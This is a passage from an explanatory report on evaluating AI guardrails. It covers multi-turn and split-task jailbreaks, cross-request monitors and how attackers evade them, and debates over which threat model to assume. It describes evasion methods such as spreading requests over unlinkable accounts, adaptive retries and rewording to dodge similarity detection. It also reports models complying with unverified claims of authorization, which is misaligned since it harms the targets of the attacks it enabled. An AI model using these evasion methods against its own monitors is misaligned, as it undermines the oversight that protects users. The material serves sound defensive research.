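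The attacker also has to tell when an attack has worked. FAR.AI used three automated judges with a checklist for each request, but its formula counts only the target model's tokens, not the judges'. Timm and colleagues checked whether replies were relevant and specific, but not whether they were correct. An attacker without training in chemistry may have to pay someone to check an answer, or risk acting on a wrong one. Timm and colleagues cite research suggesting that jailbreaks lower answer quality less in more capable models, so this risk may shrink as models improve.

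A dollar figure can also be too high. Many attackers don't need a universal jailbreak, because they only need one question answered. Others can copy a published jailbreak for free.

Dollar figures also change with a provider's prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, lower than for the previous version. At these rates, 1,000 attempts that each use 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost $48. If Anthropic halved its prices, the same attempts would cost $24, and the model would look half as robust with the same guardrails.

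FAR.AI's price covers only the first discovery of a jailbreak. The attacker's real cost also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. A $278 jailbreak that works for a year costs less than a dollar a day, but if the provider blocks it after a day, the attacker has to pay for another search.

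## Long conversations and requests spread over accounts

Most of the attempts counted so far were separate messages that a filter could judge individually. An attacker can also spread a single attack over a long conversation, several sessions or many accounts. Papers call several of these arrangements "multi-turn", although each gets past a guardrail in a different way.

### Four meanings of "multi-turn"

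- In a scripted conversation, the attacker writes all the messages in advance and sends them in order, whatever the model replies. *MultiBreak* (2026) is a large collection of such scripts. A filter that reads only the newest message misses the earlier ones that give it its meaning.
- In an adaptive conversation, the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message. The filter also misses the direction of the conversation, such as a slow drift toward a forbidden topic or a refused request that comes back in other words.
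- With repeated fresh attempts, the attacker opens a new session each time but uses what earlier attempts revealed. The evolutionary search in the 2025 re-test worked this way. The filter reads each attempt in full, but it misses the series of failures that would show someone is searching for a way through.
- In a split task, the attacker divides a harmful task into harmless-looking parts, requests them in separate sessions or from separate accounts, and combines the answers elsewhere. There may be nothing in any single message for the filter to detect.

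A guardrail that reads the whole conversation may detect attacks that use scripted or adaptive conversations. Repeated fresh attempts and split tasks may not be detectable within any one conversation, so detecting them requires monitoring across requests. CASCADE tested only single messages, so it covers only repeated attempts.

### The 2024 human study

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced human testers with six automated single-message attacks. Both were used against four versions of Llama 3 8B trained to resist jailbreaks, with no filters around them. For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three testers worked independently, each spending up to 30 minutes. They used a chat page and saw only the model's replies.

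| Guardrail | Best automated attack | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

RR is the training method behind Circuit Breakers, which also failed in the 2025 re-test. CYGNET is closed, so its scores of zero come from its developers' own paper. Li and colleagues warn against comparing these scores directly with the human result.

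The study produced 537 successful jailbreaks with 2,912 messages, or about five messages each. On the 240 requests, 92% of the successes took more than one message.

For three of the four guardrails, a low success rate for automated attacks was a poor guide to how the guardrail would fare against people. The study doesn't show how much the multi-turn conversation itself contributed, because the testers also differed from the automated attacks in being human and in being free to send as many messages as they could in half an hour. Li and colleagues suggest that future work restrict human testers to one message. The model and guardrails are also more than two years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products.

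### Fifteen attempts against a model without memory

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark from the machine-learning conference ICML, measures repeated attempts in separate sessions, although its subtitle describes them as multi-turn. In each of its 21 scenarios, a model does a task, such as assessing a vendor or listing the action items from a meeting, and the attacker controls part of what that model reads. An attacking model writes that text, sees the response and the benchmark's feedback, and tries again, up to 15 times. The defending model has no memory of earlier attempts.

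Jain and colleagues used three models as both attackers and defenders and ran 945 contests. The table shows the success rate of attacks against each defending model if scoring stops after a given number of attempts.

| Attempts | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

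In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher rates for 15 attempts, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Either way, a developer who scored only the first attempt would have reported almost no successful attacks, and the combined rate was still rising at the fifteenth attempt.

More attempts help partly because the attacker learns from them. On three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts, either with or without a record of what they had already tried. Attackers with the record succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, and those without it succeeded in none. The samples are small, but the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

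### The conversation or the extra attempts

A conversation of ten messages gives the attacker ten chances to learn something about the guardrail. If it succeeds more often than a single message, the reason may be the extra chances rather than the conversational format. In *MultiBreak*, conversations succeeded more often than single messages when each had one attempt, and the gap widened as the conversations got longer. But an attempt with six turns sends six messages to the model, so the comparison holds the number of attempts equal but not the number of queries.

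*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gave every method 12 calls to the target model per task. The tasks were 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, and the table gives the share the attacker answered correctly.

| Target model | Best of three single-message attacks | Adaptive conversation | Split task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.7% | 20.7% | 46.0% |
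| o3 | 56.7% | 53.3% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.7% | 13.0% | 50.6% |

With the number of queries held equal, the conversational attack had no clear advantage over single-message attacks. It beat the best of three single-message methods on only one of the seven models tested, o3-mini, and by less than the margin of error. Comparing one method with the best of three slightly favors the single-message attacks, but the conversational attack also performed only about as well as one of the three on its own, a method that rewrites its prompt after each refusal.

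Splitting the task helped on some models, especially GPT-5, but part of its lead over jailbreaks may come from guessing. In a split attack, a weaker, unguarded model chooses the final answer and is sometimes right by luck, whereas a refused jailbreak scores zero.

Continuing the same conversation can hurt the attacker, because earlier failed attempts stay in the model's context. Jain and colleagues tested this on three scenarios, with 54 contests in each condition.

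| What the attacker expected | Defender without memory | Defender with memory |
|---|---|---|
| A new session each time | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| One continuing conversation | 3.7% | 14.8% |

Memory protected the model against an attacker who treated every attempt as new, but it helped an attacker who planned a continuing conversation. The second attacker still did worse overall. Almost all of the protection came from one scenario, the meeting summary, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, they fell only from 13 to 11, so memory is not a general defense.

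The budget also changes how conversational attacks compare with each other. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five published methods first with up to 50 messages per request, as their developers had intended, and then with ten. On GPT-5, the success rate of the most successful method fell from 81% to 46%, while another method's stayed at about 24%. When three different judges also had to agree that an attack had succeeded, the method that had reached 81% scored 11%, and a different method came first.

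An average can also hide which categories account for the gain from extra turns. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for agents that make payments, compares single-turn and multi-turn attacks in six categories. In one category, unauthorized transfers rose from 1 in 2,184 with single-turn attacks to 112 in 2,183 with multi-turn attacks. In the other five together, they rose from 9 in about 34,500 to 18 in about 32,700. Multi-turn attacks were therefore nearly 14 times as successful across all six categories, but only about twice as successful across those five.

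A fair comparison of single-message and multi-turn attackers gives both the same number of messages to the target, counting every turn, retry and restart. The single-message attacker must be free to revise the message after each reply, or the test will measure the effect of feedback instead of the effect of conversation. Both attackers also need the same requests, skill and judge. Separate results for each technique show whether one technique accounts for the whole difference between the attackers.

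### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains split tasks with a harmless example. Someone building a robot might ask separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The questions have little in common except that their answers all serve one project. If that project were a weapon, a filter that checked each question separately would have to detect it from something as ordinary as a question about batteries.

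In a 2025 case that Anthropic disclosed, attackers directed Claude at about thirty organizations. They used a separate program to split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Refusal training offers little protection when a harmful task is split into separate questions. Liao and colleagues divided 600 harmful goals into five questions each and put them to eight models, which answered about 90% of the questions without any refusal. Within a model family, larger models tended to give answers that were more useful once combined. In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions and 48% of the parts they were split into.

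Filters do poorly too. Brown and colleagues measured how well Llama Guard ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. Training it on examples of each raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

Attackers can also split the tasks they give to agents. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) divided 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts each and used three guard models to check that each part looked harmless on its own.

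### Image-era detectors of repeated queries

Image researchers built the first cross-request monitors for machine-learning models. A black-box attacker who searches for an adversarial example has to send many nearly identical pictures, and a detector can look for them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, describes a detector that stores each account's recent queries. A neural network $h$ turns every picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. The detector flags a new picture $x$ if

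$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert h(x) - h(x_i) \rVert_2 < \tau,$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_k$ are the $k$ most similar pictures in that account's history. The developers set the threshold $\tau$ so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The provider can then close the account.

An attacker with several accounts can spread the queries so that no single history contains many similar pictures. *Blacklight* (2020) makes this criticism and presents a detector with one store for all accounts. The detector keeps short fingerprints of the pictures, which are quick to compare, and clears them once a day. The paper calculates that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), detectors like Blacklight cut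 the success of leading attacks to as little as 0%.

Those attacks had not adapted to the detectors. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports that adaptive attacks could defeat the detectors. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that the attacker varied the queries just enough to keep them from counting as similar. Requiring less similarity would catch more of these queries but also flag more innocent ones. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which all look alike.

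Detection is harder with text than with images. An attacker can vary an image only a limited amount before the search stops working, but can reword an entire jailbreak prompt. If the attacker splits a task into several requests, those requests need not resemble each other at all.

### What a monitor stores and compares

The simplest monitor for a language model keeps a history for each user. Brown and colleagues first had a classifier read a user's most recent prompts together, up to about 100. This worked until the attacker sent enough harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out of that set. They then stored the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history. With Llama 3 70B as the classifier, the ranking score rose from 0.71 for prompts read separately to 0.86 for users. Attackers who diluted their requests could still increase false alarms, and the method works only if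 the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, dropped that condition and compared requests from all accounts. If the example assistant used their monitor, each request would go through four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor reads the conversation and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
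2. A separate model turns the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. The system adds it to the most similar existing cluster of conversations, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious members.
4. If the request itself looks suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations from other sessions, a language model reads them together and decides whether to refuse the request.

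Comparing a request with a few cluster centers takes much less time than comparing it with every past conversation, and few requests reach the last step. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay.

The researchers tested the monitor on split cyberattacks hidden in simulated traffic. It caught them about 30% earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time. Testers with white-box access attacked the monitor for two months, and the researchers improved it. After that, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. The monitor can therefore help against repeated fresh attempts as well as split tasks.

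The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew. These tests used 10 to 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, and a real service has far more. The harmless traffic came from coding and web tasks and may have included few security professionals, whose requests would look most like the attack.

Clustering by meaning can also separate questions that serve the same goal. In the robot example, questions about batteries and motors may land in different clusters. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to group questions by their hidden goal rather than their topic. It found related questions better than much larger general-purpose models did, and filters that read those questions together recognized more of the harmful ones.

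### False alarms and privacy

Innocent users also send similar requests. Students in the same class ask similar questions before a homework deadline, and a company's scripts may send the same template from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) examines how this similarity limits a monitor that looks for groups of accounts. The attackers in the study wanted to copy a model rather than jailbreak it, but the monitor faces the same problem.

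Suppose that groups of innocent users who behave exactly like the attackers appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and that the provider accepts false alarms in at most a share $\alpha$ of weeks. If the monitor catches the attackers with probability $\beta$, it also flags the innocent group with probability $\beta$. False alarms then occur in at least $\pi\beta$ of weeks, so

$$\beta \le \frac{\alpha}{\pi}.$$

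Suppose that a group of innocent users who look identical to the attackers appears in 5% of weeks. If the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the attackers at most 20% of the time. A better classifier can't raise this limit unless the two groups differ in some way.

Khilar tested monitors on a public log of real chats. The monitors caught simple copying campaigns, spread over 50 accounts, in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But when a few accounts ran an ordinary benchmark on the model, one monitor raised an alarm about 80% of the time, as often as it did for copying. The 50 accounts also made up at least 14% of those under observation, whereas they would be 0.05% of the accounts on a service with 100,000. When attackers controlled 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, no monitor both caught them and kept false alarms low.

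Cross-request monitoring also requires the provider to keep more data about every user. A per-user monitor has to retain people's most suspicious prompts, which may include medical or legal questions, for as long as the provider wants to be able to connect them. A monitor that compares accounts may show the same reviewer several strangers' conversations. Blacklight's fingerprints reveal less than stored text, but a language model can't use them to judge what someone was trying to do. Deleting data sooner protects users, but it also lets an attacker avoid detection easily by waiting longer between requests.

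### What providers report

Providers have disclosed some of what they look for across accounts. According to Khilar, Anthropic reported in 2026 that attackers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models, and Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. Khilar adds that providers first try to link accounts through network, payment and device data, which a determined attacker can disguise.

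The UK AISI ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks and then recommended monitoring traffic in batches, because such a search is hard to stop by checking each message separately. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI developed countermeasures to the search. Disclosures like these describe attacks that someone noticed, so they can't show how many went undetected.

### Accounts that can't be linked

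A split task is hardest to stop when the attacker uses a new account for each part and the provider can't link the accounts. Suppose three accounts each request one part of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to one attacker who will combine the answers, or to three strangers who each need one answer for an innocent purpose. If the requests are identical in both cases, the monitor has to make the same decision in both.

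In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of help. They allowed a guardrail to block at most 1% of these innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. None of the ten monitoring policies stopped the attacks within those limits. On types of task new to the policies, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

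These results are much worse than the clustering monitor's because Sun and colleagues matched each part of an attack with innocent requests for the same thing. The clustering monitor could use signs of a common purpose in requests that stood out from ordinary traffic. How often real attacks stand out probably varies by field, and neither study measured this on a commercial service.

A provider can treat requests from new accounts with more suspicion if the innocent users who ask for these pieces mostly have long-standing accounts. Sun and colleagues show that this works against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. But an attacker who can retry learns which kinds of account and request get through. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, this raised the attacker's success rate from 47.2% to 99.4%, even though the attacker saw only whether the system allowed or blocked each request.

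Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks would make it harder for an attacker to pose as many users, but they would also take away ordinary users' anonymity and shut out people who can't prove who they are.

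## Whether to test against the strongest attacker or the likely one

An attacker with unlimited retries, many accounts and full knowledge of the system can get past most guardrails described so far. Most people who misuse language models have none of these advantages. Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume.

### The argument for the strongest attacker

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the guardrail's design and has ample computing power, because they want to find out whether a defense works, not how hard it is to break. If testers cap the attacker's computing power, a low attack success rate may be due to the cap rather than the guardrail. Another team with more hardware or a more efficient search would then get a different result for the same guardrail.

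Nasr and colleagues take this standard from cryptography, where researchers define security against every attacker who stays within stated computational limits. The standard allows a defense to rely on the attacker's limited computing power, and many real systems are secure only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver. But Nasr and colleagues don't think a few days of GPU time is comparable, and they say a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours lacks "true complexity-theoretic security".

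Their own attacks often needed much less than that, and many of those on MetaSecAlign succeeded within a few dozen attempts.

### The argument for the likely attacker

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have limited resources and choose attacks by their return on investment, so a weakness matters in practice only if someone can exploit it for less than the result is worth. A defender should therefore try to make misuse too expensive for realistic attackers, but doesn't have to make it impossible.

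In their example, someone asks two models to write a defamatory article about a public figure. The first complies immediately and the second only on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts gives both models an attack success rate of 100%, although getting the article from the second takes ten times as much effort.

This argument also comes from security research, which has long measured a system's strength by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. Justin Gilmer and colleagues (2018) and Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) had already urged researchers who attack machine-learning systems to pay more attention to what real attackers do. Many security practitioners agree. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, gives the rule of thumb that attackers do no extra work unless something forces them to. He suspects that criminals have little need for newly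 discovered software flaws while years-old ones still earn them money.

The two groups disagree about how much work an attack must take before a guardrail counts as effective. Suppose an attack needs 100 GPUs for a day. At $3 per GPU-hour, it costs $7,200. A swindler who hopes to make $500 would not pay that, but a ransomware gang that expects a million dollars would. Nasr and colleagues would call the guardrail broken in both cases, while Ehghaghi and colleagues would say that it works against the swindler.

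However, a developer who wants to claim that misuse costs too much still needs a strong test. Let $S(x)$ be the set of all attacks that succeed on request $x$, and $c(a)$ the cost of attack $a$. The price that matters to an attacker is that of the cheapest one,

$$c^*(x) = \min_{a \in S(x)} c(a).$$

Testers find only some of the attacks in $S(x)$, so the cheapest one they find costs at least $c^*(x)$. If their cheapest attack costs $7,200, the true price is at most $7,200, and a better search might find an attack that costs $10. Designing attacks around the particular guardrail is one of the main ways to find cheaper ones, so a developer who makes an economic claim still needs to do adaptive testing.

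### What real attackers do

Some of the best evidence on real attackers comes from *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (2026), in which Cisco's security research group, Talos, analyzed prompt logs from computers running AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed these logs online, ranged from novices to experts, and mostly used closed models.

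Talos found no sophisticated techniques for getting past guardrails. Most attackers claimed to have permission or to own the target, and the models usually complied without requiring proof. Some attackers also split risky work across several sessions.

Even when a model objected, the objection often came too late or didn't last. One man with little programming knowledge asked for a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model eventually resisted, but by then it had built the basic tool, and he appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. In another case, the operator of a bulk-mail scheme asked whether it was legal. The model warned that the messages resembled phishing, then withdrew the warning after the operator made one unverified claim about where the addresses came from.

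These logs support the view that attackers take the easiest route, since no attacker in them seems to have needed anything like an 800-attempt search. But they also suggest that many tests with limited attackers are unrealistic. These attackers used a plausible story about authorized security work, and a static set of elaborate jailbreaks may reveal little about how a model handles such a story.

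Such stories are hard to deal with because they are often true. One person in the logs was apparently a legitimate researcher who had given the model a careful list of what he was allowed to test. For some of the others, Talos could not determine whether they had permission. The models were also inconsistent. In one set of sessions, a model would not run one attack without written authorization, but in other conversations it carried out password attacks after the user briefly claimed ownership.

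Talos doesn't report how many logs it collected or how often the models refused, so readers can't calculate a success rate from its findings. The sample also leaves out careful attackers who hid their records, and probably most people who gave up after an early refusal. It is therefore good evidence that simple methods often work, but not a reliable basis for estimating how many attackers guardrails deter.

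### Whether an expert's attack reaches unskilled users

A universal jailbreak can be copied, so attackers don't each have to find their own way past a guardrail. If they did, most would have to rely on simple methods, and a test against experts would exaggerate the danger. Copying also lets attackers share the cost. If a jailbreak costs $c$ to find and $n$ people use it, the average cost is $c/n$ per person. One that takes $5,000 of an expert's time costs $50 each when 100 people share it, so a group may pay for a jailbreak that none of its members would pay for alone.

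Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long its experts need to find universal jailbreaks. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI says it has found one for every system it has tested, and that the answers it got with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the team, gives more of the timings.

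| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |
| Recent models from different providers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

Both sides of the debate could cite these figures. Every system failed, so none would satisfy Nasr and colleagues. But the time needed for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two systems released half a year apart, the kind of progress Ehghaghi and colleagues want tests to show. Davies calls time a rough metric, and the figures come from one team's work on a few systems from 2024 and 2025.

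The testers got the 10-minute result with an attack that was already public, which shows how an expert's work can spread. For the later system they had to develop a new attack, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours to do the same. A novice who obtained a finished attack could probably use it much sooner.

Companies can limit this copying by fixing jailbreaks once they learn of them, and widely shared ones are easier to notice. For example, most models in the August 2026 audit refused all the single-message prompts, which came mainly from public sources. An expert's attack therefore spreads less if the company finds and fixes it quickly. If a model's weights are public, the company cannot fix copies people have already downloaded.

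### Whether attackers switch to another model

An attacker who takes the easiest route may switch to a model that will do the job instead of attacking the guardrail. Talos describes a Spanish-speaking hacker who spent a long time trying, without success, to persuade a model to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. He then switched to an uncensored model, which complied. In at least one case, his AI agent then copied an app's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

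How much an attacker loses by switching to an unguarded model depends on how good the unguarded models are. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Open models also cost much less to run, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, and users can easily bypass their safeguards.

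For cyberattacks, then, a perfect guardrail on the best closed model would keep that model's abilities from attackers for about half a year. AISI argues that such a delay is still valuable. It uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between defenders learning of a dangerous ability and attackers getting cheap access to it. During that time, defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses.

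The choice of attacker should therefore depend on what the model adds to the help already available. If an open model gives the same help, a determined attacker has no reason to spend seven hours on a jailbreak, and a test with that attacker would reveal little about actual harm. If only the guarded model can help, attackers can't switch to another, and the most capable have a strong reason to concentrate on it. The newest models are in this position when they are released, so it is most important to test them against strong attackers.

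### Whether AI agents supply the missing skill

The case for testing against likely attackers depends partly on most of them being unskilled. Talos found that skill still had a large effect. Novices produced working tools that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated systems. AI agents did much of the work at every skill level. In one operation, an agent performed more than 4,200 actions, most of them shell commands, while its user supplied goals and occasional hints. The agent gained access to private camera recordings but failed when it tried to take over a server using a published exploit.

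Anthropic's figures seem to conflict with Talos on how much skill matters. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Each account received a risk score based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of its variation.

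The two findings are compatible because the risk score measures how concerning a case is, not how likely the attack is to succeed, whereas Talos looked at what attackers had managed to build and do. Unskilled people may now attempt more dangerous operations with AI, while skilled people still complete more of them.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The sample also includes only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Most of them used Claude to prepare attacks, and only 54 of the 832 used it to move through a network they had already entered.

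Newer models can do much more of this work alone. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026), the two models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Talos published its analysis in August, so its finding about skill may understate what a novice could do with the best current models.

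AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for this test. A member of the public would have to get past them to get the same help. As models become more capable, the main obstacle to an attack becomes the guardrail rather than the attacker's lack of skill, so a guardrail failure does more damage. This makes tests against strong attackers more important, even if most attackers remain unskilled.

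AISI found that non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group that had only the internet.

Software can also supply the skill needed to break guardrails. Specialists wrote the evolutionary search for the 2025 re-test, but anyone can now run the cheap version that Chen and colleagues released. An attacker who can't adapt it to a new target could have an open model do it. An ordinary attacker may therefore resemble the strongest attacker in tests from a year or two earlier.

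### Small frequent harms and rare catastrophes

A guardrail that sometimes fails can still prevent most of the damage if each failure does limited harm. Suppose people try to use an assistant for 10,000 scams a year, each costing its victim $500. Without a guardrail, the losses are $5 million. If the guardrail stops 99% of the scams, the losses fall to $50,000. The company can then reasonably judge the guardrail by its average performance against typical scammers.

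An average is much less reassuring when a single success could kill thousands of people. If 200 people try to get help with a weapon that deadly and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, even though the guardrail stops 99% of them on average. The most capable and persistent attackers matter most, but they have little influence on an average over everyone who tries.

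Return on investment is also a poor guide to these attackers. A swindler stops when the cost exceeds the expected profit, but someone who wants to cause mass death may spend everything they have, so a higher cost stops them only if they can't afford it.

Not every jailbreak on a dangerous topic leads to a disaster. AISI warns that its tests measure whether a model complies, not whether its answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. An attacker would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. These obstacles reduce the risk, but a guardrail test doesn't measure them, so a developer needs separate evidence to use them as an excuse for a weak result.

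Companies already treat catastrophic harms and common fraud differently. Davies attributes the gap between five hours and ten minutes on the same model to companies' deliberate investment in guarding against a narrow set of biological requests. A reasonable policy would also match the assumed attacker to the harm, using one with full knowledge and a large budget for catastrophic harms and one based on observed behavior for common fraud.

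### What each test can establish

The two approaches answer different questions, and a short calculation shows how the answers fit together. Let $n_j$ be the number of attempts at misuse each year by attackers of type $j$, $A_j$ the set of attacks available to them and $h_j$ the harm from one success. If $A$ contains every attack that a fully informed, well-funded attacker could use, it includes all the sets $A_j$. Assuming that everyone makes similar requests, the expected harm is then

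$$H = \sum_j n_j\,V(A_j)\,h_j \;\le\; V(A)\sum_j n_j\,h_j,$$

where $V$ is the true vulnerability defined earlier. The left side describes present risk, and estimating it requires data on who attacks and how. The right side is a limit on the damage that holds whatever those attackers learn.

For example, suppose that 10,000 casual attackers each succeed 1% of the time, ten experts each succeed 90% of the time, and each success causes one unit of harm. The expected harm is 109 units. If the experts' method becomes public and nobody fixes the weakness, the expected harm rises to its upper limit of 9,009 units, even though the guardrail hasn't changed.

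A full-knowledge test can establish this limit only if the testers search well, since the rate they measure is a lower bound on $V(A)$.

The serious mistake is to present an estimate of present risk as the worst case. In the example, a developer who tested only casual attackers could truthfully report an attack success rate of 1%. But if the developer then advertised that the guardrail blocks 99% of attacks, customers would reasonably expect it to hold against experts, who get through nine times out of ten. The opposite mistake also occurs. A research team that breaks a guardrail 90% of the time with full knowledge of how it works has not shown that 90% of today's attackers succeed.

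An estimate of present risk also goes out of date faster than a limit does, because the mix of attackers changes. In the example, the 1% would no longer apply once the casual attackers had the experts' method, but the 90% already accounts for that method.

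## What an evaluation of a guardrail should test and report

A customer who reads that a guardrail stops 99% of attacks can't tell whether the figure applies to today's attackers or the strongest ones. Developers can prevent this confusion by stating what they tested and letting outsiders check it. Much of the advice below predates language-model guardrails, and several of the rules appear in the 2019 guide for image classifiers.

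### Nine rules and the failures they prevent

1. State the attacker's goal, what the attacker sees, what they know about the guardrail, how many attempts they have, and whether they can use several turns or accounts. A label such as "black-box" leaves most of this open. Pratap and colleagues covered most of it in a few sentences.
2. Run the attacker that the threat model describes. GuardNet's developers allowed unlimited queries on paper but tested prompts generated in advance, so their detection rates apply to a much weaker attacker.
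3. Finish the guardrail first, then let someone who knows how it works attack it. MetaSecAlign withstood nearly all the static attacks in the 2025 re-test and almost none of the adaptive ones. If the developers then change the guardrail to stop the attack, they need a new attack, because the old one has become part of a static set.
4. Report success at several budgets. In a coding test of Claude Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100, according to Anthropic figures cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. A reader who saw only the first number would badly underestimate a persistent attacker.
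5. Include conversations in which the attacker reads each reply before writing the next message, and count every message towards the budget. DeepSeek-R1 refused every single-message prompt in the August 2026 audit but gave way in most four-turn conversations.
6. Include human attackers. Contestants in the 2025 competition broke scenarios that had defeated the automated search.
7. Read every reply that the automated judge counts as a success, and a sample of those it counts as failures. Otherwise a long search may end with an error by the judge instead of a harmful answer.
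8. Measure false positives at the same settings as attack success. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, SmoothLLM had the lowest attack success rate but refused almost every harmless request.
9. Release the code, or give outsiders an interface where they can test the guardrail. The team that re-evaluated image defenses in 2018 spent far more time rebuilding them than attacking them.

A hand check also lets testers correct a measured rate. Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and $u$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is $r$, the judge will report

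$$o = t\,r + u\,(1-r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{o-u}{t-u}.$$

FAR.AI's hand check of its leaderboard judges gave $t = 0.76$ and $u = 0.023$, so a reported rate of 50% would mean a true rate of about 65%. This correction works for a fixed list of replies but not for an adaptive search, which may produce more of the replies that the judge gets wrong. Testers therefore still have to read the reported successes.

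False-positive tests need many harmless messages. If a filter blocks none of $n$ harmless messages, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. A test on 100 messages with no false alarms is compatible with a rate of 3%. The test set should also resemble what customers send, including questions that look suspicious out of context but come from nurses, chemistry students or security staff.

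### Rewriting "blocks 99% of jailbreaks"

Suppose the company behind the example assistant advertises that its two filters block 99% of jailbreaks. Nobody could refute this, because if an outsider got harmful answers to half of their requests, the company could reply that the 99% referred to a different list of attacks, to one attempt per request, or to a share of messages instead of requests.

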